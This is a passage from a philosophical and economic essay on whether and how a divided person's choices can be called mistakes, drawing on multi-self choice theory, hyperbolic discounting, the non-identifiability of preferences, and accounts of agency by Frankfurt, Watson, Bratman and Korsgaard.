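A person's preferences can also seem inconsistent when she refuses to swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy, but would have refused the opposite swap if she had started with anchovy. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, suggested that she may be like a committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member vetoes the move to anchovy and another vetoes the move back, so she keeps whichever pizza she has. Mara might be similar. At home, her fear vetoes going to the surgery. If a friend had driven her there, the worried part might have vetoed leaving the waiting room.

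### How many parts it takes to explain anything

If a bargain between two selves can explain an apparent error, adding more selves can presumably explain more errors. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider a person who chooses one option from every possible menu, and ask how many rankings we need so that each choice is the best available according to at least one of them.

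In one of their examples, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner can have a good reason to switch rankings. As the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, a menu can carry information, and a restaurant that serves frog's legs may be one that cooks steak well.

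In general, *N* − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among *N* options. The proof starts with an option *b* that the person doesn't choose when everything is available. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If the person chooses something other than *b*, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If she chooses *b*, at least one option must have been missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice, because *b* is the best option left.

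With four options, there are 20,736 possible patterns of choice, and three rankings are enough to explain any of them, including one produced by rolling dice. Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options grows, almost all patterns need the full *N* − 1 rankings. Explaining a person's choices among twenty options with two rankings is therefore informative, because very few patterns allow it, whereas an explanation with nineteen is uninformative because nineteen rankings can explain any pattern.

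Even the smallest set of rankings that explains a person's choices may not describe how the person thinks. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine. Explaining their choices from every menu that could be drawn from sixteen wines takes four rankings, but they may simply think the cheapest wine is probably undrinkable. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the candidate in the middle takes almost as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues think it would be better to explain this voter as trying to balance two opposed considerations, which is closer to de Clippel and Eliaz's bargain.

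Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that stating exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically doesn't avoid the problem. No choices count against such a theory unless it also limits the number of selves. In the working paper behind the article, Ambrus and Rozen (2008) counted how often a person's choices depart from what a single ranking allows. For models in which rescaling the selves' preferences makes no difference, they showed that, special cases aside, at most five selves ("reasons") are needed for every such departure ("mistake").

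If we can add another self whenever a person seems to make a mistake, then she never makes one, and the word "mistake" loses its meaning. The same problem arose with Smith's bad addition. So explaining an apparent mistake by a conflict between parts is informative only if we have some reason to believe in those parts apart from the mistake itself.

### Selves at different times

The rivals can also be the same person at different times. The psychiatrist George Ainslie is known for arguing that people discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds as a reward approaches. In a simple version of his theory, a reward is worth its amount divided by one plus the delay in days:

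value = amount / (1 + delay)

Suppose someone values a reward at its amount in pounds divided by one plus the delay in days. Offered £50 now or £100 in three days, she values the £50 at 50 and the £100 at 100/4, or 25, so she takes the £50. Ten days earlier, when the rewards were ten and thirteen days away, she valued the £50 at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 at 100/14, or about 7.1, so she planned to wait. Her preference reversed two days before the £50 was available, when she valued both at about 16.7.

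Impatience alone doesn't cause this. If she discounted every reward by 10 per cent for each day of delay, the £100 would be worth £72.90 to her on the day she could take the £50. Ten days earlier, the two rewards would be worth about £25.40 and £17.40. She would always prefer the £100, because each extra day reduces both values by the same proportion. Under Ainslie's hyperbolic discounting, an extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by a much larger proportion when the reward is near than when it is far away.

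A change of plan doesn't always show that someone discounts in this way. She may have had an unexpected bill in the meantime. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine this problem for experiments in which people choose in advance and again later, when they may have learned something new. If the bill explains why she took the £50, her earlier and later selves could have had the same goals but different information.

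If nothing has changed except the date, it is hard to say which self is mistaken. The earlier self can complain that the later one threw away £50, and the later self can answer that it knew the amounts and preferred the money now. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie's basic test of rationality is whether a choice serves the person's longest-range interest, which favours the earlier self. This is how most people would judge a smoker who plans to stop and then doesn't. But the test doesn't show that the impatient self failed by its own standard, and someone who always serves her longest-range interest may never get round to enjoying anything.

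Ainslie also thinks that better information won't necessarily help. He thinks the most effective way to become more consistent is to see one's successive choices as something like a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does worse if each pursues only their own advantage. Suppose a person chooses every day between £50 now and £100 in three days. If she considers only today's choice, she prefers the £50. But if she thinks that today's choice will set the pattern for fifteen days, she has to compare fifteen payments of £50, starting today, with fifteen payments of £100, starting in three days. By the formula, the smaller payments are worth about 165.9 today and the larger ones about 166.2, so she waits. She is as impatient as before, but she is now weighing many choices together. A single lapse then seems to threaten the whole series, and Ainslie thinks that this way of controlling oneself leads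 to compulsive behaviour.

### Outcomes that are worse for every part

Ainslie's series of choices suggests a test that doesn't favour any one part. If the person faces the choice every day indefinitely and always takes the £50, each day's self is worse off than if all of them had waited, so no self can defend the pattern by appealing to its own impatience. Such an outcome is dominated, meaning that it is worse than some available alternative for every part concerned.

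The sceptic's argument relied on there being another standard by which a supposed mistake was a success. When an outcome is dominated, none of the parts provides such a standard, so we can call the outcome a failure without deciding which part represents the person.

Mara's circular preferences can leave her with a result that all three of her parts like less than where she started. Suppose she has a doctor's appointment and pays £5 to cancel it, because two parts would rather stay in bed. She then pays £5 for a taxi to work, because two parts prefer work to bed. Finally, she pays £5 to get the appointment back, because two parts prefer the doctor to work. A majority supported each step, but she is back where she started and £15 poorer. If all three parts care about money at all, each would rather have kept the appointment and the £15.

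The unanimous committee has the same problem, which is why Wentworth changed his mind about it. He had written that nothing was inherently wrong with a committee that keeps whatever it has. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he reports that another researcher persuaded him otherwise, and gives an example in which he and his co-author David have to share a pizza. The numbers show how much each of them likes the toppings.

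| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza, receive random offers to exchange it, and accept only if both prefer the new topping. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would do better to agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto. Suppose that, over a hundred evenings, the agreement turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They end up with ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom ones and the same number of anchovy, which both prefer.

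To keep the exchange even, the parts may have to decide at random when each veto applies. They also need similar expectations about which pizzas people will offer them, or they may not find terms that both accept. Wentworth concludes that such committees have an incentive to turn into a single chooser with one consistent ranking. Other writers disagree, arguing that an agent can avoid dominated choices without ranking everything. Both sides treat dominated outcomes as something to avoid, but they disagree about how to avoid them.

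### Whether each part did its best

A woman has four free hours on a Sunday. One part of her wants to work and another wants to rest. They could share the afternoon, with two hours of work followed by two hours of rest. But the part that wants to work can spoil her rest by reminding her of a deadline, and the part that wants to rest can spoil her work by making her reach for her phone. If only one part interferes, it gets three good hours and the other gets none. If both interfere, she gets one good hour of work and one of rest, and wastes the other two.

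| | Rest part leaves work alone | Rest part interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **Work part leaves rest alone** | 2 hours' work, 2 hours' rest | 0 hours' work, 3 hours' rest |
| **Work part interferes** | 3 hours' work, 0 hours' rest | 1 hour's work, 1 hour's rest |

If both parts interfere, the outcome is dominated, because sharing the afternoon would have given each of them an extra hour. But it is hard to say which part made a mistake. Interfering gets the work part three hours instead of two if the rest part leaves work alone, and one hour instead of none if the rest part interferes. The same is true for the rest part. Each part made its best reply to the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so an objector may conclude that nobody made a mistake.

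The objection is right about the parts, at least if they can't make agreements and will never meet again, but the woman may still have made a mistake. Neither part could bring about the shared afternoon by itself, but she may have been able to, for example by leaving her phone in another room until three o'clock and then shutting her laptop. If so, she passed up an alternative that was better by every standard her parts hold. If she had no way of keeping the parts apart, she was more like the pitcher plant without a lid, and the wasted afternoon was a misfortune.

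This reply assumes that the person can do things that her parts can't. Someone who believes in strong parts may object that leaving the phone in another room is also something a part does. But these parts meet again every Sunday. If a part takes an extra hour this week and this ends the truce, it gains one hour but loses an hour every week afterwards. Interfering is then a mistake by that part's own standard too, unless it cares very little about later Sundays. Selves at different times are less able to keep a truce, because Tuesday's self can't punish Monday's self for what Monday's self has already enjoyed, and can only follow its example or refuse to.

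### Sotala on coherence

Dominated outcomes also help in assessing Kaj Sotala's account of how a mind made of sub-agents behaves sensibly. For Sotala, a person is coherent if she switches to a better way of achieving her goals when she becomes aware of one. People often do this easily, as when someone points out a quicker order for doing chores. At other times they keep a habit they think is bad. Sotala attributes this to some sub-agents favouring the change and others not. The sub-agents in effect submit bids for what to do, and bids from those that guard against a repeat of past disasters carry extra weight. In his account, people change when the mind as a whole is confident enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted sub-agent blocks it, and they have enough room in their lives to try it out.

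This explains why telling someone to change is often useless, and why people may behave less consistently under threat. Fear gets more weight when a person is frightened, so adding up the weighted bids may rank the options differently than when the person is calm. If the weights never changed, each option would have a single total, and a ranking by totals can't form a cycle.

Sotala goes further and suggests that if a protective sub-agent blocks a change, not changing is better for the system as a whole. This is too generous. If whatever wins the bidding is best for the system, the system can't choose badly, and the sceptic's argument applies again in a new form. The strength of a bid shows how much influence a part has, which may have little to do with whether the part is right.

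In one of Sotala's examples, Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was dangerous, so a protective sub-agent makes him say yes to everything. This leaves him no time for himself, so a second makes him avoid people who might ask him for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Each new sub-agent solves a problem that the earlier ones left. But if the people around Eric now would accept a polite refusal, refusing sometimes would keep him safe, protect his time and spare him the exhaustion. His present behaviour would then be worse for all three sub-agents, even though they won the bidding.

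### When one part gains

The test can mislead when parts agree only because they have different beliefs. For example, the part of a woman that wants to work may welcome a promotion because it expects longer hours, while the part that wants to rest welcomes it because it expects shorter ones. At least one of them is wrong about the hours. We should therefore compare outcomes using the same facts for every part, and the agreement may then disappear.

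A more serious limit is that one satisfied part is enough to keep an outcome from being dominated. When Mara stays at home, her health and later her work may suffer, but her fear has avoided another day of possible bad news. If that is all the fear wants, no alternative that involves a diagnosis is better for every part of her. To call her choice a mistake, we would have to give her health more weight than her fear, which the test doesn't require.

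It is also easy to protect an outcome from the test by adding parts. The wasted Sunday afternoon was worse for both the part of the woman that wanted to work and the part that wanted to rest, but someone could say that a third part enjoyed looking at her phone and got what it wanted. Such a part may exist, but if the only evidence for it is that she spent two hours on her phone, it has the same weakness as Kalai and colleagues' nineteenth ranking, because we could have invented such a part whatever she had done.

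## Telling a mistake from a goal by watching behaviour

If anyone can invent a part of Mara that wanted whatever she did, watching her for longer may not help. Suppose an observer has watched her all her life and can predict what she would do in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this observer could not tell from her behaviour alone which of her acts were mistakes. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer.

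### Comfort, health or illness

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a goal, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The goal assigns a number to every act in every situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The planner turns a goal into behaviour, and it includes all her intelligence, ignorance and bias. If *π* stands for what she does in every situation, an explanation fits when

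*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer knows *π* but has to find both *p* and *R*, which is like having to find two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten.

At least three explanations fit Mara's staying away from the doctor. She may want comfort and pursue it perfectly, in which case she has made no mistake. She may want health but pursue it badly because fear distorts her planning. Or she may want to be ill but always do what a frightened person with the opposite goal would do. She would then eat vegetables, wear a seat belt and avoid the doctor, just like a frightened person who wants to be healthy. In that case, eating vegetables and wearing a seat belt are mistakes, and avoiding the doctor is one of the few things she does that serves her goal.

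The comfort explanation may look doubtful if Mara also goes running in the rain, but the observer can adjust the goal or the planner until together they fit her behaviour. Any goal fits any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the goal and produces *π* regardless. For example, Mara's main goal could be to collect stamps, if she were very bad at pursuing it.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories will always make the same predictions, we can use either. The choice between two explanations of Mara's behaviour matters even if they make the same predictions, because a friend who wants to help her should ring the surgery if she wants health and leave her alone if she wants comfort. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that someone who knows nothing about the goal has no safe choice. Whatever the friend does, Mara could have a goal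 for which her loss is at least half the largest loss any choice could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Nobody seriously believes that Mara plans backwards, and people usually dismiss such ideas by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

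Suppose the shortest program that predicts all Mara's behaviour has 1,000 lines. No explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because anyone who has its planner and goal can predict what she does by running the planner on the goal. But an observer can add a few lines to the program to specify that Mara always wants to do what it predicts. This explanation is about as short as any can be, and it makes her perfectly rational. It takes about as few extra lines to specify that she wants nothing and acts as predicted anyway, or that she always wants to avoid what she does and fails every time.

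Even if the 1,000 lines are already about health and fear, the observer can use them to predict what Mara will do without calling any of them a goal or a bias. A sensible explanation has to distinguish the goals from the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this would take a lot of extra information, because the explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. If they're wrong, the sensible explanation may be as simple as the silly ones, but it still won't be much simpler.

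The backwards explanation is even harder to exclude because it is nearly as simple as the sensible one. It reverses both the goal and the planner, which adds only a couple of minus signs. For example, if the sensible explanation is that a person wants to be healthy but pursues health badly, the backwards one is that they want to be ill but tend to choose actions that prevent illness.

The proof assumes that the programs are in a "reasonable" computer language, one that can express operations like reversing a goal in a few lines. Without this assumption, someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Mara is a single character long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so a critic could reject the proof by choosing one with human ideas about goals and errors built in. But then the sensible explanation would be favoured mainly because of those ideas,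 not because it is simple. The proof also assumes that the observer knows Mara's behaviour perfectly, which makes the observer's task easier, since an observer who knew less would have even more explanations to choose from.

Allowing sub-agents also increases the number of possible explanations. Suppose one part of Mara is in charge at home, another at work and a third among friends. If each part could be pursuing comfort perfectly, health badly or illness backwards, there are 27 possible explanations instead of three. The multi-self models of choice assumed that each self picked what it ranked highest, but if the parts can also be incompetent, the observer can attribute an error to any of them or to none.

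### Chocolate, nuts and a spun wheel

In Armstrong's example of the problem, a person watches a film scene and then states how much she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scene, someone wonders what to pay for the chocolate and spins a wheel, which lands on either 1p or £100. The viewer offers £1 if it landed on 1p and £3 if it landed on £100. In another scene, someone bites into the bar, which either contains nuts or doesn't. The viewer offers £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with them.

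The viewer's behaviour looks alike in the two cases, because one detail changes and the price triples. Yet most people would say that she likes nuts in one case and that the wheel biased her in the other, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Three anchorings* adds a case in between, in which people would pay less for the same chocolate if the seller was rude. Some would call this a bias, because rudeness doesn't affect the taste, while others would think it reasonable not to reward a rude seller.

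A bias can make a person's preferences look reversed. Suppose a bidder at an auction values dark chocolate at £3 and milk chocolate at £1. The auctioneer describes the milk chocolate as "sweet", which raises her bid by £2, and the dark as "sour", which lowers it by £2. She bids £3 for the milk and £1 for the dark, just as an unbiased person who prefers milk would. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, combines this bias with anchoring and finds six mixtures of taste and bias that produce the same bids. In some of them, the bidder names prices close to numbers she has just heard because she enjoys doing so, not because of an anchoring bias.

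An obvious test is to let her choose which number she hears. If she enjoys naming nearby prices, she should ask for a low number so that she can enjoy it while paying less. If she is only biased, she might ask for the price she was already going to bid, or pick a number at random. Armstrong replies that this test relies on hidden assumptions, for example that bidders want to keep their money and either know how to avoid the bias or think the number doesn't matter. These are reasonable assumptions about people, but the observer didn't learn them from the bids.

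Armstrong proposes looking inside the person. In his model, the viewer has a modeller, which represents the question, and an assessor, which sets a price, and both receive the film. After the scene with the nuts, the modeller passes on the question of what a bar with nuts is worth. After the scene with the wheel, it passes on only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth, but the price still shifts because the assessor also received the scene. In this model, an influence counts as a preference if it passes through the person's representation of the question, and as a bias if it affects the price by another route.

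Armstrong then describes an agent that offers the same prices but whose modeller includes the number on the wheel and leaves out the nuts. By his criterion, this agent has a taste for high numbers and a bias about nuts. He accepts this conclusion, though he wouldn't call the agent human. So the criterion can distinguish two agents whose behaviour is identical, which the observer couldn't do.

The criterion is less reliable in some ordinary cases. Someone may love a brand of chocolate for its trace of vanilla without having noticed the vanilla. The vanilla influences the price she would pay but isn't part of the question she is asking, so the criterion counts her taste as a bias. The criterion can also miss errors. If a viewer thinks a bar must be good because someone paid £100 for it, the price is part of her question, but her reasoning is still bad if the price came from spinning a wheel.

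Whether Mara's dread was a bias depends on what she was asking herself. If she was asking whether she was ill, it was a bias, because it influenced her answer without being part of the question. If she was asking whether she would be happier not knowing, her dread was relevant, and she may have preferred to stay at home. If different parts of her were asking different questions, we can't tell from the criterion which question was hers.

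### Choices that never conflict

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid guessing at goals by ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

If the same viewer were offered the chocolate after both spins of the wheel, she might buy it for 50p each time and refuse to pay £5 each time, so the bar would rank above 50p and below £5. At £2, she might buy it after seeing £100 but not after seeing 1p. Bernheim and Rangel would then leave the bar and the £2 unranked, without trying to decide which choice was the mistake.

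This assumes that the wheel is not part of what she is buying. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice for her. The bar would still contain nuts, but only the person choosing would have had the number in mind. They admit that people may disagree about what counts as part of the purchase, as they probably would about the rude seller.

Their rule also works when preferences are circular. Suppose Mara picks the doctor over work, work over bed and bed over the doctor, but picks the doctor when all three are available. She never chooses work when she could see the doctor, or bed when she could work, so the doctor ranks above work and work above bed. Bed and the doctor stay unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking is never circular, provided we know what she would choose from every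 finite set of options.

Their rule gives the same results as asking what is better for all the selves if each setting of the wheel activates a separate self with a consistent ranking and every self could face the same options. The rule therefore serves much the same purpose as the test for dominated outcomes, but people can use it without believing that the selves exist.

By this rule alone, no choice is ever a mistake, because nothing on a menu ranks above what the person picked from it. Bernheim and Rangel discard a choice only if separate evidence suggests that the person misunderstood her options. They place the mistake in that understanding rather than in what she chooses given it. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. An observer who saw only that step might conclude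 that the visitors wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would look instead at what the visitors do when they notice the traffic. They call a choice a mistake if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options and her choices in other situations contradict it.

If Mara stayed at home because she thought the surgery had no appointments, when it did have some, this definition could count her choice as a mistake. If she stayed at home out of fear, her choice could count as a mistake only if there was evidence that the fear stopped her from taking in facts about the cough or the doctor, and if she chose the doctor once she did take them in.

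### An inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this class of methods. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that prevents it from acting on them. They object that nobody explains how this agent reasons or where its preferences come from.

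In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who already owned one and could sell it gave a median price of $7.12, while those who were choosing between a mug and money gave $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the gap seems irrational. But we can't tell from the prices whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine a man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information, but otherwise leave him as he was. They ask whether the cake's position would then stop affecting his choice. It's hard to see why it would, since Joe hadn't miscalculated anything and just wanted the cake more when it was in front of him.

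This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know what Joe really prefers. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who don't claim that consistent preferences lie beneath every choice and leave options unranked where choices still conflict. Infante and colleagues also accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two companies sell the same electricity and confusing prices lead a customer to pick the more expensive tariff, we can reasonably call the choice a mistake, because the prices can be ranked objectively.

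The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended the idea of correcting preferences. As Infante and colleagues explain, he regards a preference as a judgement that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant. Such a judgement can be mistaken because it rests on a false belief, even if there is no second agent inside the person who judges correctly. *'On the Econ within'*, a later reply to Hausman by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

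*The econ within or the econ above* answers them by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, corrected preferences are a more coherent version of the ones she has, so no inner agent needs to have reasoned its way to them. But coherence alone can't settle the price of the mug, because a student who always said $3.12 would be as coherent as one who always said $7.12.

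### Evidence that could break the tie

If Mara says that she wants to be well, most of us would drop the idea that she is pursuing illness. In doing so, we assume that she knows what she wants and is reporting it sincerely. Without that assumption, her words don't help, because speaking is also behaviour. A complete record of what she does already includes what she says, and a planner that works backwards could produce the same words. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

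If Mara later regrets staying at home, her regret suggests a mistake only if we also assume that it comes from having failed a goal she had at the time. People also regret sensible bets that they happened to lose.

Bets can reveal false beliefs. Infante and colleagues describe a method that the economists Kőszegi and Rabin proposed for inferring what people believe from the gambles they choose. If a gambler would rather have £10 on black than on red after a run of reds, he presumably thinks black is more likely, and we can check this against the wheel. The method assumes that he wants the money equally whichever colour wins, and doesn't just enjoy winning on black.

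Physical evidence can show that a process was active. If Mara's pulse races whenever she passes the surgery, she is probably afraid, but her fear could be distorting her pursuit of health, or avoiding the surgery could be one of her goals. Bernheim and Rangel use brain research on addiction to go further. They argue that one system in the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and that repeated drug use makes it malfunction when the user sees things associated with the drug. They therefore discount choices people make in the presence of those cues. This assumes that the system is supposed to predict rewards accurately, which is a claim about its function, not only about what it does.

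Knowing the mechanism behind a choice can reveal more about a person's goal than the choice alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to him, think from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would have to be sure that we had correctly identified that process as an estimate of her chances. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, though only with further assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

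Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show how much an observer can learn by assuming that a person's beliefs are known. They study people who rate the work of AI systems and may misunderstand what they are rating. In one example, someone rating computer programs misses a security flaw in one of them. If she has noticed no flaws in the other programs either, an observer can't tell from her ratings whether she likes or dislikes flaws, and an observer who assumes she saw everything may conclude that she likes them.

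Lang and Forré treat a person's rating of a program as the sum of the features she believes it has, weighted by how much she values each one. Suppose she gives a flawed program 1 point because she sees that it works but misses its flaw, and gives another working program −4 because she notices its flaw. If she believes the programs are otherwise the same, a flaw is worth −5 to her. An observer can then tell that her first rating was a mistake by her own values.

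This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it assumes both what she believes and how her beliefs and values produce a rating. Lang and Forré say that nobody is likely to know a person's beliefs this precisely, and they look for methods that need less knowledge. With Mara, a similar method might show that she stayed at home because she underestimated what eight weeks of coughing meant. It would still have to assume a single set of values behind her choices, so it couldn't show whether avoiding bad news was one of her own values or only a value of the fearful part of her.

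## Whose standard counts as the person's own

The simplest view is that a value is Mara's own if it determines what she does. Fear has kept her at home, so avoiding bad news is her standard now. If worry gets her to the surgery next month, health will be her standard then. This view needs no inner judge above the competing parts. It also relies on what people do, which is often a better guide than what they claim to care about.

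But it leaves Mara very few ways to go wrong. She could still make a mistake by her fear's standard, for instance by opening a hospital letter that she took for a bill, but letting the fear decide could never itself be a mistake. Examples from Gary Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, make this hard to accept. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they want. If the mother acted on her urge, this view would imply that she had met her own standard, which she would deny.

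Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide what counts as a person's own, other than simply choosing whichever part prevails. Most of them wanted to explain freedom and responsibility, but their answers apply to error too, because someone who fails to meet her own standard has made a mistake if she could have met it.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971, in an essay that Watson reprints, that a person's own desires are the ones she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. A second-order desire is a desire about desires, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to crave the drug to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

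Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take it and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded, so the craving is his own even though he couldn't have resisted it. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire moves him. He may have conflicting desires and reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but neither taking it nor refraining would be a defeat for him.

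Mara could be like any of the three. If she wishes dread would stop controlling her life, she fails by her own standard when she stays at home. If she is glad of the dread because it spares her bad news, she doesn't fail by it. And if she doesn't know that dread affected her decision, she may have no view about whether it should. Frankfurt's account then gives no answer, although this is the kind of case where we want one.

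Watson objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If two parts of Mara are already competing, a wish that one of them should win is a third competitor, and we still don't know why it should count as more her own than the other two. She might be a wanton about the wish, too. Frankfurt had anticipated this and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson thinks this reply is either lame or an admission that the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire.

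He seems to be right that people stop asking, and life would be exhausting if they didn't, but they can settle on a bad standard. Frankfurt allows that someone may form a second-order volition without serious thought. Suppose Mara decides on a whim that she wants to be the kind of person who ignores a cough. On Frankfurt's account, she would then fail by her own standard if worry led her to see a doctor.

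### Values and plans

For Watson, a person's own standard lies in what she values, meaning what she thinks good and not just what attracts her. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex has real value but that celibacy offers him more. The other thinks his inclinations are the work of the devil, so he sees no reason to act on them. Their desires could be equally strong, but only the first man values what he goes without. On this account, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good and defensible life.

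A person's values have more authority than a craving because she cannot step back from all of them at once. She can reject one value only by judging it from others that she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no point of view left from which to judge or act.

The account depends heavily on the cool moment. Watson admits that a desire can colour what someone thinks good while it lasts, and that habits of upbringing can pass for values, as when a person who sees no reason to stay married still recoils from divorce as wicked. Mara may calmly say that she values not making a fuss, and it would be hard to tell whether this is a value or a respectable name for her dread. Calm also doesn't show where a value came from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth, might calmly defend lives that others designed for them. Watson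 raises this case against Frankfurt and concedes in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own essay. He also suspects that if a person's values are split severely enough, "to have more than one standpoint is to have none". If so, a deeply divided person could not be mistaken by her own standard, because she would not have one.

Michael Bratman, in the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), gives authority to plans. A plan settles a question so that a person needn't keep reopening it, and she can build other plans on it. Bratman is especially interested in policies about what to count as a reason. For example, someone might decide to give no weight to spite when she deals with her colleagues. She may still feel spiteful, but the policy is her own in a way that the spite isn't, because such policies connect her earlier and later decisions and help make them the decisions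 of one continuing agent. A policy is therefore more than another competing desire. The account also covers people who have settled on one way of life though they can't say it is better than another.

A policy can organise a person's life badly. Suppose Mara decided at twenty never to see doctors, and has since chosen her friends and her work to suit. Ringing the surgery would disrupt a policy that much of her life depends on. Bratman can criticise the policy if it clashes with her other plans or her beliefs, and he can say that she sometimes has reason to reconsider it. But if she has followed a bad policy for long enough, it may clash with few of her plans or beliefs.

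### Combat and constitution

Christine Korsgaard thinks we go wrong earlier, when we picture reason and passion as two forces fighting for control. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, an essay first published in 1999, she calls this the combat model. If an action is just the outcome of a struggle between forces inside someone, it is hard to see how it differs from a blush or a muscle spasm. If we add that the person chooses between reason and passion, then she is identical with neither, and we can't say on what principle she chooses. If she compares their merits, she has already sided with reason, because reason is what compares merits, and it is unclear how she could ever choose passion.

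Korsgaard prefers a constitutional model, which she finds in Plato's *Republic*. Plato compares the soul to a city with rulers, auxiliaries who enforce the rulers' decisions, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who provide what the city needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit (the part that shows itself in anger and indignation) and appetite. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. Plato tells the parts apart by their conflicts, as when a thirsty man refuses a drink that he thinks will harm him. Korsgaard points out that the same procedure operates when he drinks, with his thirst making the proposal and the man accepting it.

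On this model, a part does wrong by taking over another part's job. For example, a president who goes to war without the agreement of Congress that the constitution requires has usurped Congress's role in the decision. An action is the person's own when it comes from the whole procedure, so she is not identical with any one part, even her reason.

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) develops this point through Kant's political philosophy. Suppose a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want democracy, and two want Solomon to rule alone. The ninety-eight can't settle this by outvoting the two, because the two groups disagree about whether the majority should decide. Kant's solution is a constitution with separate offices, under which officials act for the people and nobody has to own the power to rule. In the same way, reason has authority in the soul because the person's constitution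 gives it the job of deciding, and it must decide for the good of the whole.

If this is right, we can't find Mara's own view by going with what most of her worried, ambitious and tired parts favour, because two of them have no better claim to be Mara than the third does. It was legitimate for her fear to make her consider staying at home, but not for it to settle the question, say by keeping her from thinking about how long she had been coughing.

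### Whether a badly constituted person can make a mistake

If only a unified person can act, someone whose fear has taken over may not be acting. Staying at home would then be something that happened to Mara, like a spasm, and it couldn't be her mistake. Socrates comes close to accepting this kind of conclusion in the *Republic*. He argues that thieves must treat each other justly to get anything done together, and that a completely unjust soul, which is at war with itself, can therefore achieve nothing. Korsgaard admits that this seems to go against the facts, since we see unjust people achieving things everywhere.

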